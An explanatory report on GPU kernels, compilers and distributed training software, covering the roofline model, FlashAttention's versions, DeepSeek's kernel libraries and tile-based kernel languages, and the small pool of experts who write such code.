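# The small pool of human experts in GPU kernels, compilers and distributed training systems

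## The software layers that make AI chips usable

Low-level AI software is the code between the model a researcher describes and the chips that do its arithmetic. It includes kernels (small programs that each perform one operation on the chip), the compilers that translate kernels into machine instructions, and the libraries that move data among thousands of chips. The chips are accelerators, which are processors for highly parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Most people who build AI models write only in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which calls the lower layers for them.

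Knowledge of these layers has spread largely by word of mouth. Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, called it "tribal knowledge" and judged that even many experienced practitioners do not understand the part of the GPU that does most of the computation. AI agents, which write, run, time and revise code in a loop, now write many kernels. This gives more practical importance to the old staffing question of who could write, check or repair this software without AI. The answer depends on what the work consists of, and running a single line of model code involves most of it.

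### From one line of code to the chip

In PyTorch the line might be `y = x @ w`, which multiplies a matrix `x`, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word), by a matrix `w` of the model's weights. Operations like this one make up most of the arithmetic in language models. Peake estimates in *AI Chip Architectures* that training a frontier model takes about 10^25 multiply-and-add steps, nearly all of them inside matrix multiplications.

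When a line of PyTorch code runs, the framework checks that the tensor shapes fit, looks up the number format and the device, and launches a suitable kernel. Alternatively, a compiler can first rearrange the whole sequence of operations. PyTorch does this with `torch.compile`, and JAX uses the XLA compiler. XLA supports TPUs, CPUs and GPUs, according to Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX*. Much of the gain from compiling comes from fusion, in which one kernel does the work of several, so intermediate results are not written to main memory and read back.

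Programmers write kernels for Nvidia GPUs in CUDA, the company's programming platform, usually in a dialect of C++. The source code describes what one thread does, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* walks through a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread calculates its position in the lists from its thread number and block number, checks that the position is within bounds, and adds one pair of numbers.

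Nvidia's compiler turns that kernel into 22 instructions of PTX, an instruction language for an idealised GPU. One of them adds the two numbers, and the others fetch parameters, compute addresses, test the bound, and load and store data. Another program, `ptxas`, then translates PTX into SASS, the machine code of a particular GPU. Machine code for one major GPU generation will not run on the next, but a program that includes its PTX can leave the final translation to the driver on the user's machine. Software from 2018 can therefore run on a GPU from 2025. Nvidia documents PTX thoroughly and SASS hardly at all, though a tool described in Nvidia's *CUDA Binary Utilities* prints the SASS inside a compiled kernel.

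The chip is the bottom layer. A GPU consists of many near-identical cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Nvidia reports that its newest data-center GPU, Rubin, has 224 SMs with four tensor cores in each. A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds the result to a running total, all in one instruction. Nvidia builds such circuits to save energy. By Patel and Chen's figures, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to issue an instruction and about 1.5 to do a simple 16-bit operation, so a chip that issued one instruction per operation would use twenty times as much energy issuing instructions as doing arithmetic. Nvidia added tensor cores in 2017, and programs use them through special PTX instructions. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) found that on Blackwell, the generation before Rubin,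 the matrix instruction translates to different machine instructions for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit inputs.

### Memory and tiles

Tensor cores are so fast that the hard part is supplying them with numbers. An accelerator has a large, slow memory and several small, fast ones. Nvidia's *Blackwell Tuning Guide* lists up to 180 GB of main memory and a 126 MB cache that all the SMs share. Each SM also has its own registers, shared memory, and 256 KB of tensor memory, which stores the running totals of matrix multiplications. The 148 SMs on a Blackwell B200 have about 39 MB of tensor memory in total.

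A weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes 134 MB, so it does not fit even in the shared cache. The kernel has to cut the matrices into tiles, small rectangular blocks that fit in fast memory. It loads one tile of `x` and one of `w`, multiplies them, adds the result to a tile of running totals, and repeats with the next pair. When a tile of totals is complete, the kernel writes it back to main memory.

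Larger tiles let the kernel use each number it loads more times. With square tiles 64 numbers wide, each number takes part in 64 multiplications before the kernel discards it. With tiles 512 wide, it takes part in 512, so the kernel does eight times as much arithmetic for each byte it loads from main memory.

### The roofline

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, turned this trade-off into a simple model of performance. For any kernel on any chip:

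attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of additions and multiplications the kernel does for each byte it moves. If it is low, memory bandwidth limits the kernel's speed and the tensor cores sit idle part of the time. If it is high, the arithmetic rate limits the speed and faster memory would not help.

Nvidia's product page for Rubin lists a peak of 4,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes a second, so a kernel needs about 208 operations per byte to reach full speed. (A preliminary datasheet from June 2026 listed 22 trillion bytes a second, which would lower the threshold to about 182.) When multiplying large matrices of 16-bit numbers, a kernel that uses square tiles of width *b* performs roughly *b*/2 operations per byte. A kernel that computes each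 output number separately, reloading its inputs every time, performs half an operation per byte.

| How the kernel divides the work | Operations per byte | Highest speed on Rubin (trillion operations/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each output number separately | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.24% |
| Tiles of 16 × 16 | 8 | 154 | 3.8% |
| Tiles of 64 × 64 | 32 | 614 | 15% |
| Tiles of 256 × 256 | 128 | 2,458 | 61% |
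| Tiles of 512 × 512 | 256 | 4,000 | 100% |

All five kernels return the right answer, so a test that compares only outputs would pass them all, even though the slowest takes more than 400 times as long as the fastest. In the fastest kernel, the running totals of a 512 × 512 tile fill 1 MB at 32 bits each, four times the tensor memory of a Blackwell SM. Several SMs therefore have to divide the tile between them and share its inputs, for instance through a copy instruction that delivers one load from main memory to many SMs at once.

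Better kernel code cannot fix every cause of slowness. A chatbot produces its answer one token at a time, so `x` has a single row, and the kernel must read every weight to use it once. It therefore does about one operation per byte, which is under half a percent of Rubin's peak. Operators recover speed by stacking many users' requests into one matrix. With *B* rows, the multiplication does about *B* operations per byte, as long as *B* is small compared with the other dimensions, so Rubin needs around 208 tokens at a time to approach its peak. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025) gives 240 for one of Google's TPUs and just under 300 for Nvidia's older H100.

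Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, applied the same calculation to a single matrix instruction inside the chip. For one common block shape, the instruction takes 48 clock cycles to read its inputs from shared memory and only 32 to do the arithmetic, so the arithmetic hardware is idle for a third of the time, however well the programmer has arranged everything else. Doubling one dimension of the block makes both steps take 64 cycles.

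Even a kernel whose roofline limit is the chip's peak arithmetic rate rarely reaches it. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured about 96% of the theoretical peak on a B200, while Austin and colleagues put normal use of the same GPU at 80 to 85%. The figures differ because microbenchmarks keep the tensor cores saturated with independent instructions, hundreds at a time in Chen and Patel's case, while real kernels usually have one to four in flight. With four in flight, Chen and Patel's throughput topped out at 78 to 80% of peak.

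### Outwards to thousands of chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, so software also has to split the line `y = x @ w` across several. Suppose two chips each take half the columns of `x` and the matching half of the rows of `w`. Each chip multiplies its halves to get a partial sum for every entry of the output, and the chips then have to exchange these partial sums and add them up.

An exchange of this kind is a collective operation, in which a group of chips combines or redistributes data. Nvidia's NCCL library provides five main ones. AllReduce adds up every chip's data and gives the total to all of them, which is what the example needs. Reduce gives the total to only one chip. Broadcast copies one chip's data to the rest, AllGather gives every chip all the pieces, and ReduceScatter adds the data up and gives each chip a share of the total. Training uses these operations constantly,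 because chips that have processed different text must sum their gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, before the next step.

The roofline model also applies to communication between chips. Austin and colleagues give an example of two TPUs that each do 197 trillion operations a second and share a link that carries 45 billion bytes a second in each direction. The link limits speed unless the dimension along which the chips split the matrices exceeds 8,755. Unlike the single-chip threshold, this one does not depend on the number of tokens, so an engineer who applies the single-chip rule and adds tokens will gain nothing.

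Bandwidth falls with distance. A Rubin GPU reads its own memory at 19.2 trillion bytes a second, reaches the other 71 GPUs in its rack over Nvidia's NVLink connections at 3 trillion, and reaches the network beyond the rack at 0.45 trillion. Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 of these GPUs. The difference in measured speed between two routes can be larger than the difference in their rated bandwidth. On a machine with eight H100s, NVLink has seven times the bandwidth of PCIe, the standard connection between components in a computer, but a Manning textbook chapter reports that AllReduce ran at about 475 billion bytes a second over NVLink and only 8 to 12 billion over PCIe.

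The network is also falling behind the chips. *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025), from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, compares Nvidia's flagship GPUs of 2020 and 2024. Between them, 16-bit arithmetic sped up by a factor of 7.2, main memory by 5.1, links inside a machine by 3 and links between machines by 2. Standard libraries such as NCCL suit bulk transfers of contiguous data, but Hazy Research found that custom communication kernels can run much faster when chips must exchange small pieces of data in the middle of a computation. This gives specialists more code to write by hand.

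### Four kinds of expert

A PyTorch user has to know the shapes of the matrices, the name of a number format and how many chips are available. For a long time that was enough. Austin and colleagues recall that Alex Krizhevsky had to write difficult CUDA code by hand to make image-recognition networks fast, but within a couple of years libraries had made this unnecessary for everyone else. They say the same may happen to today's scaling techniques, but they expect leading research to soon be inseparable from knowing how to run models efficiently on large groups of chips. For now, four overlapping specialisms cover that knowledge.

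Kernel writers need to know the chip's physical layout, including parts that PyTorch never exposes. Blackwell's SMs come in groups of unequal size, because Nvidia disables different defective units on each chip. If a kernel launches its threads in clusters that do not divide evenly into those groups, its results are still correct, but some SMs sit idle and part of the work runs serially. Published advice can conflict. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran recommend 64 × 64 tiles because these make full use of the path into tensor memory, while Chen and Patel found that instructions working on 64 rows reach at most half of peak speed and that 128 rows reach nearly all of it. For raw arithmetic, Chen and Patel's result is the safer guide, since they varied the instruction's shape directly. Kernel knowledge also becomes outdated. On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, 128 threads had to issue a matrix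 instruction together and held the result in their registers, whereas on Blackwell one thread issues it and the result goes to tensor memory that the programmer must allocate and free.

Compiler engineers are responsible for the translation. They must know which instructions each generation of hardware offers and be sure that every rearrangement preserves the program's results for all inputs, because a mistake in a compiler can affect every model it compiles. They also have to read the compiler's output. Chen and Patel at first read an SM's own shared memory with a PTX instruction that can also reach neighboring SMs. The compiler turned it into a generic load, which never reached the memory's full 128 bytes per cycle. A plainer PTX instruction produced a different machine instruction that did. Both versions loaded the same data, and the cause of the difference in speed was visible only in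 the SASS.

Distributed-systems engineers work on the cluster as a whole. They need to know which chips share which links, how to overlap communication with computation, and what happens when one chip drops out. Every chip in a group must join the same collective operations in the same order, or the rest wait indefinitely. Nvidia's current NCCL manual covers fault tolerance, aborting a group's communication, and functions to shrink or enlarge a group of chips. This work is becoming less distinct from kernel writing, since Rubin kernels can send data directly to another GPU while they are still computing.

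Numerics specialists decide how few bits a computation can use without losing too much accuracy. A low-precision format stores numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, which saves memory and time but adds rounding error. The error builds up in the running totals as well as in the inputs. Patel and Chen explain that Hopper's tensor cores kept the totals of 8-bit multiplications in a 22-bit format, so training code had to move them to the ordinary cores at intervals to protect the model's accuracy. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that, with 16-bit inputs, a B200 had half the throughput when it kept totals in 32 bits instead of 16. When they ran two open language models at lower precision, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 2% with 8-bit numbers and by 8 to 9% with 4-bit weights. Rounding doesn't trigger an error message, so engineers have to measure the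 model's predictions to detect the loss.

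## How a fast kernel is written, and what small teams have gained

Attention lets each token in a text use information from the other tokens. The computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length, so in long texts it takes up much of a language model's running time. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) described a kernel that computes attention exactly and runs several times faster than the standard code, even though it does more arithmetic.

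### Why ordinary attention is slow

Attention on a text of N tokens starts from three matrices, Q, K and V (queries, keys and values), each with N rows and d columns. It has three steps:

S = Q Kᵀ
P = softmax(S)
O = P V

S contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each row of the output O is then a weighted average of the rows of V.

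Q, K, V and O have N × d entries, but S and P have N × N. In OpenAI's GPT-2, N is 1,024 and d is 64, so S is 16 times the size of Q. The standard code runs the three steps one after another. It writes S to main memory and reads it back, then does the same with P, so it moves an N × N matrix to or from this slow memory four times. Steps such as masking, which hides some tokens from others, add more transfers. Earlier researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, but they ignored the time it takes to move data, so many of their methods cut the arithmetic without running any faster.

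Working in tiles would avoid writing S out, but softmax makes this hard. Each weight depends on the total of its whole row, and a kernel that has loaded only the first tile of K cannot yet compute that total.

### The running softmax

The solution is to keep a running average and correct it as each tile arrives. Suppose that, for one row, the exponentials of the four scores are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The right answer is (10 + 60 + 120 + 80) / 10 = 27. A kernel that has processed only the first two scores calculates (10 + 60) / 4 = 17.5 and stores that average along with the total, 4. When the other two arrive, it multiplies 17.5 by 4 to recover 70, adds 120 and 80, and divides by the new total of 10. The result is again 27, and the kernel has not stored any of the weights.

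Real scores can be large enough for their exponentials to overflow, so kernels first subtract the largest score in the row. The largest score is also unknown until the end, so the kernel tracks a running maximum *m* as well as the running total *ℓ* and the running output *o*. For each new tile of scores *s* and values *v*, it calculates:

m′ = max(m, largest s)
ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)
o′ = (e^(m − m′) ℓ o + Σ e^(s − m′) v) / ℓ′

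The factor e^(m − m′) rescales the old results whenever a larger score turns up.

In the full kernel, the outer loop loads a tile of K and V into fast on-chip memory. The inner loop goes through the tiles of Q, does all three steps of attention on the chip, and writes back only the updated output and the running statistics, so the kernel never stores S or P in full.

Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates gradients and normally reads S and P again. FlashAttention instead recomputes S and P tile by tile from Q and K, using the stored statistics, and this recomputation accounts for the extra arithmetic.

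### Counting memory accesses

Standard attention makes on the order of Nd + N² accesses to main memory. FlashAttention loads K and V into the fast memory in pieces of about M numbers, where M is how many numbers the fast memory can hold, so it needs about Nd/M pieces to get through both matrices. For each piece it reads all of Q, which is Nd numbers, so it makes on the order of N²d²/M accesses in total.

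For long texts, FlashAttention therefore makes about M/d² times fewer memory accesses. With 100 KB of fast memory and 16-bit numbers, M is 50,000, so the factor is about 12 when d is 64 and about 3 when d is 128. These bounds ignore constant factors. In practice, Dao and colleagues counted up to nine times fewer accesses.

They also proved that no exact method can beat this growth rate at every size of fast memory between d and Nd. The proof uses the top of that range, where M is about Nd. There FlashAttention makes about Nd accesses to slow memory, and any algorithm needs about that many just to read the inputs. The theorem does not rule out better methods at smaller sizes or better constants.

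Their measurements on GPT-2 medium cover a forward and backward pass on an Nvidia A100, the company's flagship GPU of 2020:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Run time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but takes less than a fifth of the time. An A100 moves 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes a second, so the 40.3 GB that standard attention moves takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, or about half to two-thirds of its run time. The 4.4 GB that FlashAttention moves takes under 3 milliseconds. When Dao and colleagues varied the tile size, run time fell as tiles grew to a width of about 256. Beyond that, other factors, such as the arithmetic, limited the speed.

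The gain in a whole training run was smaller and depended on the code it replaced. On eight A100s, GPT-2 medium took 21.0 days to train with the widely used Hugging Face code, 11.5 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 6.9 days with FlashAttention. Compared with the Nvidia code that held the speed record for training BERT, an older language model, FlashAttention cut the time only from 20.0 minutes to 17.4. It also made longer inputs practical. GPT-2 small with a 4,096-token context trained in 3.6 days and predicted text better than the Megatron-LM version, which took 4.7 days with a quarter of the context.

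### Three more versions in four years

The first version still reached only 25 to 40% of the A100's peak arithmetic rate. Working alone, Dao raised this to between 50 and 73% in *FlashAttention-2* (2023) by dividing the work differently among the chip's threads, which roughly doubled the speed. *FlashAttention-3* (2024), by Jay Shah, Dao and four others, redesigned the kernel for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2.

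FlashAttention-3 cannot run on Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, because Nvidia dropped the matrix instruction it depends on, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention FlashAttention-4 Fast and Flexible*. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), by a team of six that again includes Dao, reports that the bottleneck also moved. Blackwell's tensor cores do twice as many operations per clock cycle as Hopper's, but the circuit that calculates exponentials is no faster. For a typical tile on Blackwell, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles. On Hopper the multiplications would take 4,096, leaving plenty of time for the exponentials to finish alongside them.

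The team calculated some of the exponentials with ordinary arithmetic instead. The exponent in 2^x splits into a whole-number part and a fractional part. Floating-point numbers store their power of two in a separate group of bits, so the whole-number part needs only a shift and an addition. A cubic polynomial approximates 2 raised to the fractional part. Its largest error is about 600 times that of the hardware circuit, but rounding the result to 16 bits introduces an error more than 40 times larger than the polynomial's, so the loss of accuracy hardly shows in the output. The kernel calculates only 10 to 25% of the entries this way because the method uses up registers.

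Zadouri and colleagues also relaxed the running softmax, so that their kernel rescales old results only when a new maximum would change them by a factor of more than 256. It corrects for the skipped steps in the final division. When each token may attend only to earlier ones, the kernel hands out the longest pieces of work first, a scheduling rule from the 1960s. On Hopper, this ordering alone added 4 to 8% to its speed in one common configuration.

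FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations a second on a B200, or 71% of peak, which is not far below the limit that Chen and Patel found with four matrix instructions in flight. It was up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, a higher-level kernel language, and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's closed library. Zadouri and colleagues helped Nvidia's engineers add the techniques to later versions of cuDNN, which now perform about as well as FlashAttention-4.

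Others have since adapted the design. *MpFA* (2026) mixes 4-bit and 8-bit inputs, and *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) changes the softmax step. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) has one author, who used AI tools to help develop the code and then reviewed the results.

### DeepSeek and the reduced H800

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with export rules, cutting NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 billion bytes a second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company's engineers therefore avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, which needs fast links, and gave each GPU its own network card for communicating with the rest of the cluster.

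V3's design made communication harder still. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers, each token passes through only eight of many small sub-networks called experts. DeepSeek spread these over 64 GPUs in eight machines, so tokens constantly travel to other GPUs and back. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that communication would take about as long as computation.

They dealt with this partly by overlapping communication with computation. Their method, DualPipe, feeds data into a 16-stage pipeline of GPUs from both ends, so each GPU has a forward step from one batch and a backward step from another to work on at the same time. One step computes while the other communicates. This requires two copies of the model's parameters, which the engineers had enough memory for because the model's experts were spread across so many GPUs.

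They also designed the routing around the bandwidth of each link. By their figures, NVLink carried 160 billion bytes a second inside a machine and InfiniBand carried 50 billion between machines. Each token may go to at most four machines. It crosses InfiniBand once per machine and goes to the GPU in the matching position, which forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold its experts. Because NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, each token can go to an average of 3.2 experts per machine without causing a queue. Across four machines, that allows about 13 experts per token, well above the eight that V3 uses.

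The custom kernels that do this work occupy only 20 of each GPU's SMs. Different groups of threads handle sending, forwarding and receiving, and the kernels shift threads between these tasks as the load changes. The engineers wrote some PTX by hand, mainly to keep communication traffic out of the cache that the other SMs need for computing. They report that with these measures, communication could overlap almost entirely with computation.

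### The releases of February 2025

In late February 2025 DeepSeek published five code repositories in five days, all listed in Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025). In its *Open Infra Index* (2025), DeepSeek called itself "a tiny team" and the code "battle-tested in production".

FlashMLA is an attention kernel for generating answers. It handles DeepSeek's own form of attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. *FlashMLA* (Li, 2025) has only one named author and reports up to 580 trillion operations a second on an H800, a little over half of the chip's 16-bit peak.

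DeepEP, the communication library, sends tokens to experts on other GPUs and collects the results. It includes kernels for the two-step route through InfiniBand and NVLink. Developers have since ported it to AMD's chips, and *DeepEP (AMD version)* credits nine DeepSeek authors.

DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library for multiplying matrices in low-precision formats, supported only 8-bit numbers on Hopper GPUs at its release. By April 2026 it also covered Blackwell and 4-bit numbers, and listed nine authors. DeepSeek kept it small, with few core kernel functions and little of the heavy C++ template code common in such libraries. The company reports speeds that match or exceed those of expert-tuned libraries, including 1,550 trillion 8-bit operations a second on an H800, around three-quarters of the chip's peak.

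The other two releases work across the whole cluster. Optimized Parallelism Strategies includes DualPipe, and the Fire-Flyer File System, or 3FS, supplies data to the GPUs from many storage machines at once.

The author lists of FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM overlap heavily. They contain 13 people in total, and Jiashi Li is on all three. FlashMLA, at least, has since grown. RepoPilot, an automated analysis service, counted 17 active contributors to it, the busiest of whom made 28% of recent commits.

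### Changing the model to suit the kernel

DeepSeek took the approach further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where its engineers merged sending tokens, computing the experts and returning the results into one kernel, MegaMoE. It processes experts in small waves and starts computing each wave as soon as its tokens arrive. The engineers measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times over strong versions that kept the steps separate, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. They also calculated how much computation a given link bandwidth can support. In V4-Pro, each token sent to an expert needs 6,144 operations per byte transferred, so a bandwidth of one billion bytes a second is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. They recommended that future models drop activation functions that use exponentials, because these delay the matrix multiplications. Zadouri and colleagues found the same imbalance in attention.

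DeepSeek's engineers faced a problem like the one softmax posed for FlashAttention. The company's recent models keep several parallel streams of data between layers and mix them with coefficients calculated from the streams themselves. A kernel had to read all the data to calculate the coefficients, then read it again to apply them. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the engineers changed the model so that each block uses the coefficients from the previous block. One kernel can now do both steps in a single pass, which halves the memory traffic of the original version. Their own tests showed a negligible loss in quality. They could make this change because DeepSeek both designs the model and writes its kernels.

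### The impact of small teams

A few people can speed up every model that uses a given operation, because their kernel is easy to copy. Dao wrote the second FlashAttention alone, and PyTorch, which much of the field uses, has integrated the kernels. DeepSeek's libraries are also used outside the company. When V4 came out in April 2026, LMSYS (2026) announced that its open serving system, SGLang, already ran the model with FlashMLA and DeepGEMM. There are fewer people who can do this work than the field needs. In a recorded talk, AI Engineer's *AI Kernel Generation* (2025), Natalie Serrino, a co-founder of the inference company Gimlet Labs, said the field had too few experts for its problems and that they were overworked.

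These cases are weak evidence about small teams in general, though. People know about FlashAttention and DeepSeek's libraries because they succeeded. Small groups that spent six months on a kernel and ended up slower than cuDNN would have had little reason to publish, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the published cases. Author lists are also a poor measure of effort because they leave out how long each person worked and who paid for the hardware. DeepSeek's "tiny team" had a cluster of 2,048 GPUs and a training framework that its own engineers built from scratch.

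The size of the gain also depends on what would have happened otherwise. FlashAttention cut GPT-2's training time by two-thirds compared with common code, but cut BERT's by only 13% compared with Nvidia's best code. FlashAttention-4's advantage over cuDNN disappeared once Nvidia adopted its methods. The published speedups are consistent with a small team having saved Nvidia a good deal of work, but also with Nvidia closing the gap on its own a little later. Openness is a stronger argument for the small team, because cuDNN is closed and PyTorch's developers needed attention code they could modify.

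Both groups also built on Nvidia's work. Dao and colleagues began with attention code from Nvidia's Apex library, which its author, Young-Jun Ko, explained to them. Shah and his co-authors thanked three Nvidia engineers for helping them understand Hopper. One of FlashAttention-4's six authors works at Nvidia, and the team wrote the kernel in CuTe-DSL, Nvidia's Python-based language for tile-level code. DeepSeek credits Nvidia's CUTLASS library as the inspiration for DeepGEMM, which still needs CUTLASS to build.

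## Kernel languages that work on tiles

FlashAttention-4 and DeepGEMM both build on CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of C++ building blocks for kernels, and both use a hand-written plan for which threads load data and which compute. Other languages let a programmer describe operations on whole tiles and leave some of that planning to a compiler or library, so a fast matrix multiplication takes a few dozen lines. These languages differ in how much of the chip they expose to the programmer, which affects how fast a kernel runs and how much the programmer has to learn.

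### The same multiplication in CUDA and in Triton

Triton began as Philippe Tillet's research at Harvard. In *Triton* (2019), Tillet, Kung and Cox presented a language whose basic object is a tile of fixed shape, with a compiler that turns operations on tiles into GPU code. They argued that Nvidia's libraries covered only a limited set of operations, so researchers with a new idea needed an expert to write a kernel for it or had to accept a slow one. Tillet later joined OpenAI, which released an extended version in July 2021, according to AI Business' *OpenAI launches Triton, a programming language for building neural networks* (2021).

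Take the multiplication C = A × B on 16-bit numbers. A Triton programmer writes a program that calculates one tile of C, and the GPU runs a copy of it for every tile. In outline:

```
acc = a 128 × 128 tile of zeros
for each step of 64 along the dimension that A and B share:
    a   = load the next 128 × 64 tile of A
    b   = load the next 64 × 128 tile of B
    acc = acc + dot(a, b)
store acc as a tile of C
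```

A CUDA C++ programmer writes a program for one thread. Threads run in warps, groups of 32 that execute instructions together, and several warps form a block with its own pool of fast shared memory. On a GPU such as the A100, the same loop becomes:

```
work out this thread's position in its warp and block
for each step along the shared dimension:
    copy this thread's part of the next tiles into shared memory
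    wait until every thread in the block has finished copying
    load the pieces the tensor core needs into registers, in the order it requires
    issue the tensor-core instruction, keeping the totals in registers
    wait until no thread still needs the old tiles
convert this thread's totals to 16 bits and write them to main memory
```

Real CUDA code is longer, because a fast kernel loads the next tiles while it is still using the current ones. In its announcement of Triton, OpenAI put the whole multiplication at about 25 lines of Python. That announcement and a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean list who makes each decision:

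| Decision | CUDA C++ | Triton |
|---|---|---|
| How large the tiles are | Programmer | Programmer |
| How tiles are spread over the chip's cores | Programmer | Programmer |
| Which thread handles which numbers | Programmer | Compiler |
| How to merge small memory reads into large ones | Programmer | Compiler |
| What to keep in shared memory, and where | Programmer | Compiler |
| Where threads wait for one another | Programmer | Compiler |
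| How to arrange data for the tensor cores | Programmer | Compiler |
| When to use the tensor cores | Programmer | Compiler |

The compiler can make these decisions because the program states what happens to each whole tile. The compiler that Tillet and colleagues described allocates shared memory by working out when the program first and last uses each tile, so that tiles that aren't needed at the same time can occupy the same space. To place the waits, it goes through the program keeping a list of shared-memory locations written since the last wait. Before an instruction that reads one of them, it inserts a wait and empties the list. It keeps a second list to stop the program from overwriting data that other threads may still be reading. CUDA programmers do this reasoning themselves, and if they leave out a wait, the kernel may return wrong answers only some of the time.

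The programmer still chooses the order in which tiles are computed, which affects speed because neighboring output tiles share inputs. Triton's official tutorial, *Matrix Multiplication*, gives an example in which matrices A and B are each 9 × 9 tiles. If the first nine output tiles form a row, the kernel needs one row of A and all of B, or 90 input tiles. If they form a 3 × 3 square, it needs three rows of A and three columns of B, or 54 tiles. On an A100, the second order can raise the speed from 220 to 245 trillion operations a second. Programmers usually find the best tile size by trial and error. On Nvidia GPUs, the tutorial's kernel tries 16 combinations of settings for each new matrix shape and keeps the fastest.

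### Languages that hide more, and languages that hide less

Nvidia adopted the same division of labor in December 2025 with CUDA Tile, whose launch insideHPC covered in *NVIDIA Introduces CUDA 13.1 with CUDA Tile* (2025). The programmer splits the work into blocks and the data into tiles, and Nvidia's software maps both onto threads. CUDA Tile is built on an instruction language called Tile IR. Nvidia's *Focus on Your Algorithm* compares Tile IR to PTX because it is meant to make tile programs portable between GPU generations. Most people will use CUDA Tile through cuTile, a Python library, although Nvidia has since added C++ support. In January 2026 Nvidia also announced a way to compile Triton kernels through Tile IR.

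*CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) groups TileLang, a 2025 language by Lei Wang and ten co-authors, with Triton and cuTile. All three hide the hardware behind tiles, and languages of this kind often schedule the work automatically. Ye and colleagues object that this keeps programmers from expressing the techniques that make expert kernels fast, such as giving different warps different jobs.

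CUTLASS, at the other end, gives programmers control over nearly everything but requires them to learn a layout algebra called CuTe. A layout maps a logical position, such as row 3 and column 5, to the place that holds the number, and the algebra gives rules for combining layouts. CuTe DSL, its Python interface, removes the C++ templates but keeps the algebra. In February 2026 AMD introduced a counterpart for its own chips, which *FlyDSL* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents as a way to make expert-level kernel writing faster. AMD's *Porting High-Performance HIP Kernels to FlyDSL* contrasts it with Triton, which hides many details, and says that readers who know CuTe should find it familiar. Gluon, from Triton's developers, is between the two extremes. It uses Triton's compiler but has the programmer allocate shared memory and place the waits.

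*ThunderKittens* (Spector, Arora and colleagues, 2024) presents a C++ library from Hazy Research that aims to handle most kernel programming with a small set of tools. It provides tiles based on 16 × 16 blocks, operations on them that resemble PyTorch's, and a template in which some threads load tiles while others compute or store results. The library chooses data layouts itself, and it can reject a multiplication at compile time if an input has the wrong layout. Programmers can still write ordinary CUDA wherever the library falls short. They can change a single number to set how many tiles the kernel loads in advance. In a matrix multiplication on an H100, raising it from one to four increased the speed from 260 to 760 trillion operations a second.

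### Measured gaps to expert code

In Tillet and colleagues' first results, Triton roughly matched cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed matrix library, on a GTX 1070, a gaming GPU without tensor cores. Both exceeded 90% of the chip's peak performance on some tasks. cuBLAS was faster on some matrix shapes because it used an algorithm that could run more of the work in parallel.

Later GPUs depend more on specialized instructions, and Triton has not always supported these quickly. Spector and colleagues wrote kernels for linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention, that ran up to 14 times as fast on an H100 as popular kernels written in Triton. That is partly a comparison of effort, since the Triton kernels did not use the H100's newest matrix and copy instructions. The gaps are much smaller for matrix multiplication, which everyone optimizes:

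| Language | Test | Speed relative to expert code |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA C++ | 32-bit matrix multiplication by one programmer | About 95% of cuBLAS |
| Triton | 16-bit matrix multiplication, 4,096 wide | 88% of cuBLAS |
| cuTile | Matrix multiplication on an RTX 5080 | Over 90% of cuBLAS |
| ThunderKittens | 16-bit matrix multiplication, 8,192 wide, on a B200 | 98% of CUTLASS |
| HipKittens | Attention backward pass on an AMD MI355X | 101% of AMD's assembly at 4,096 tokens, 93% at 8,192 |

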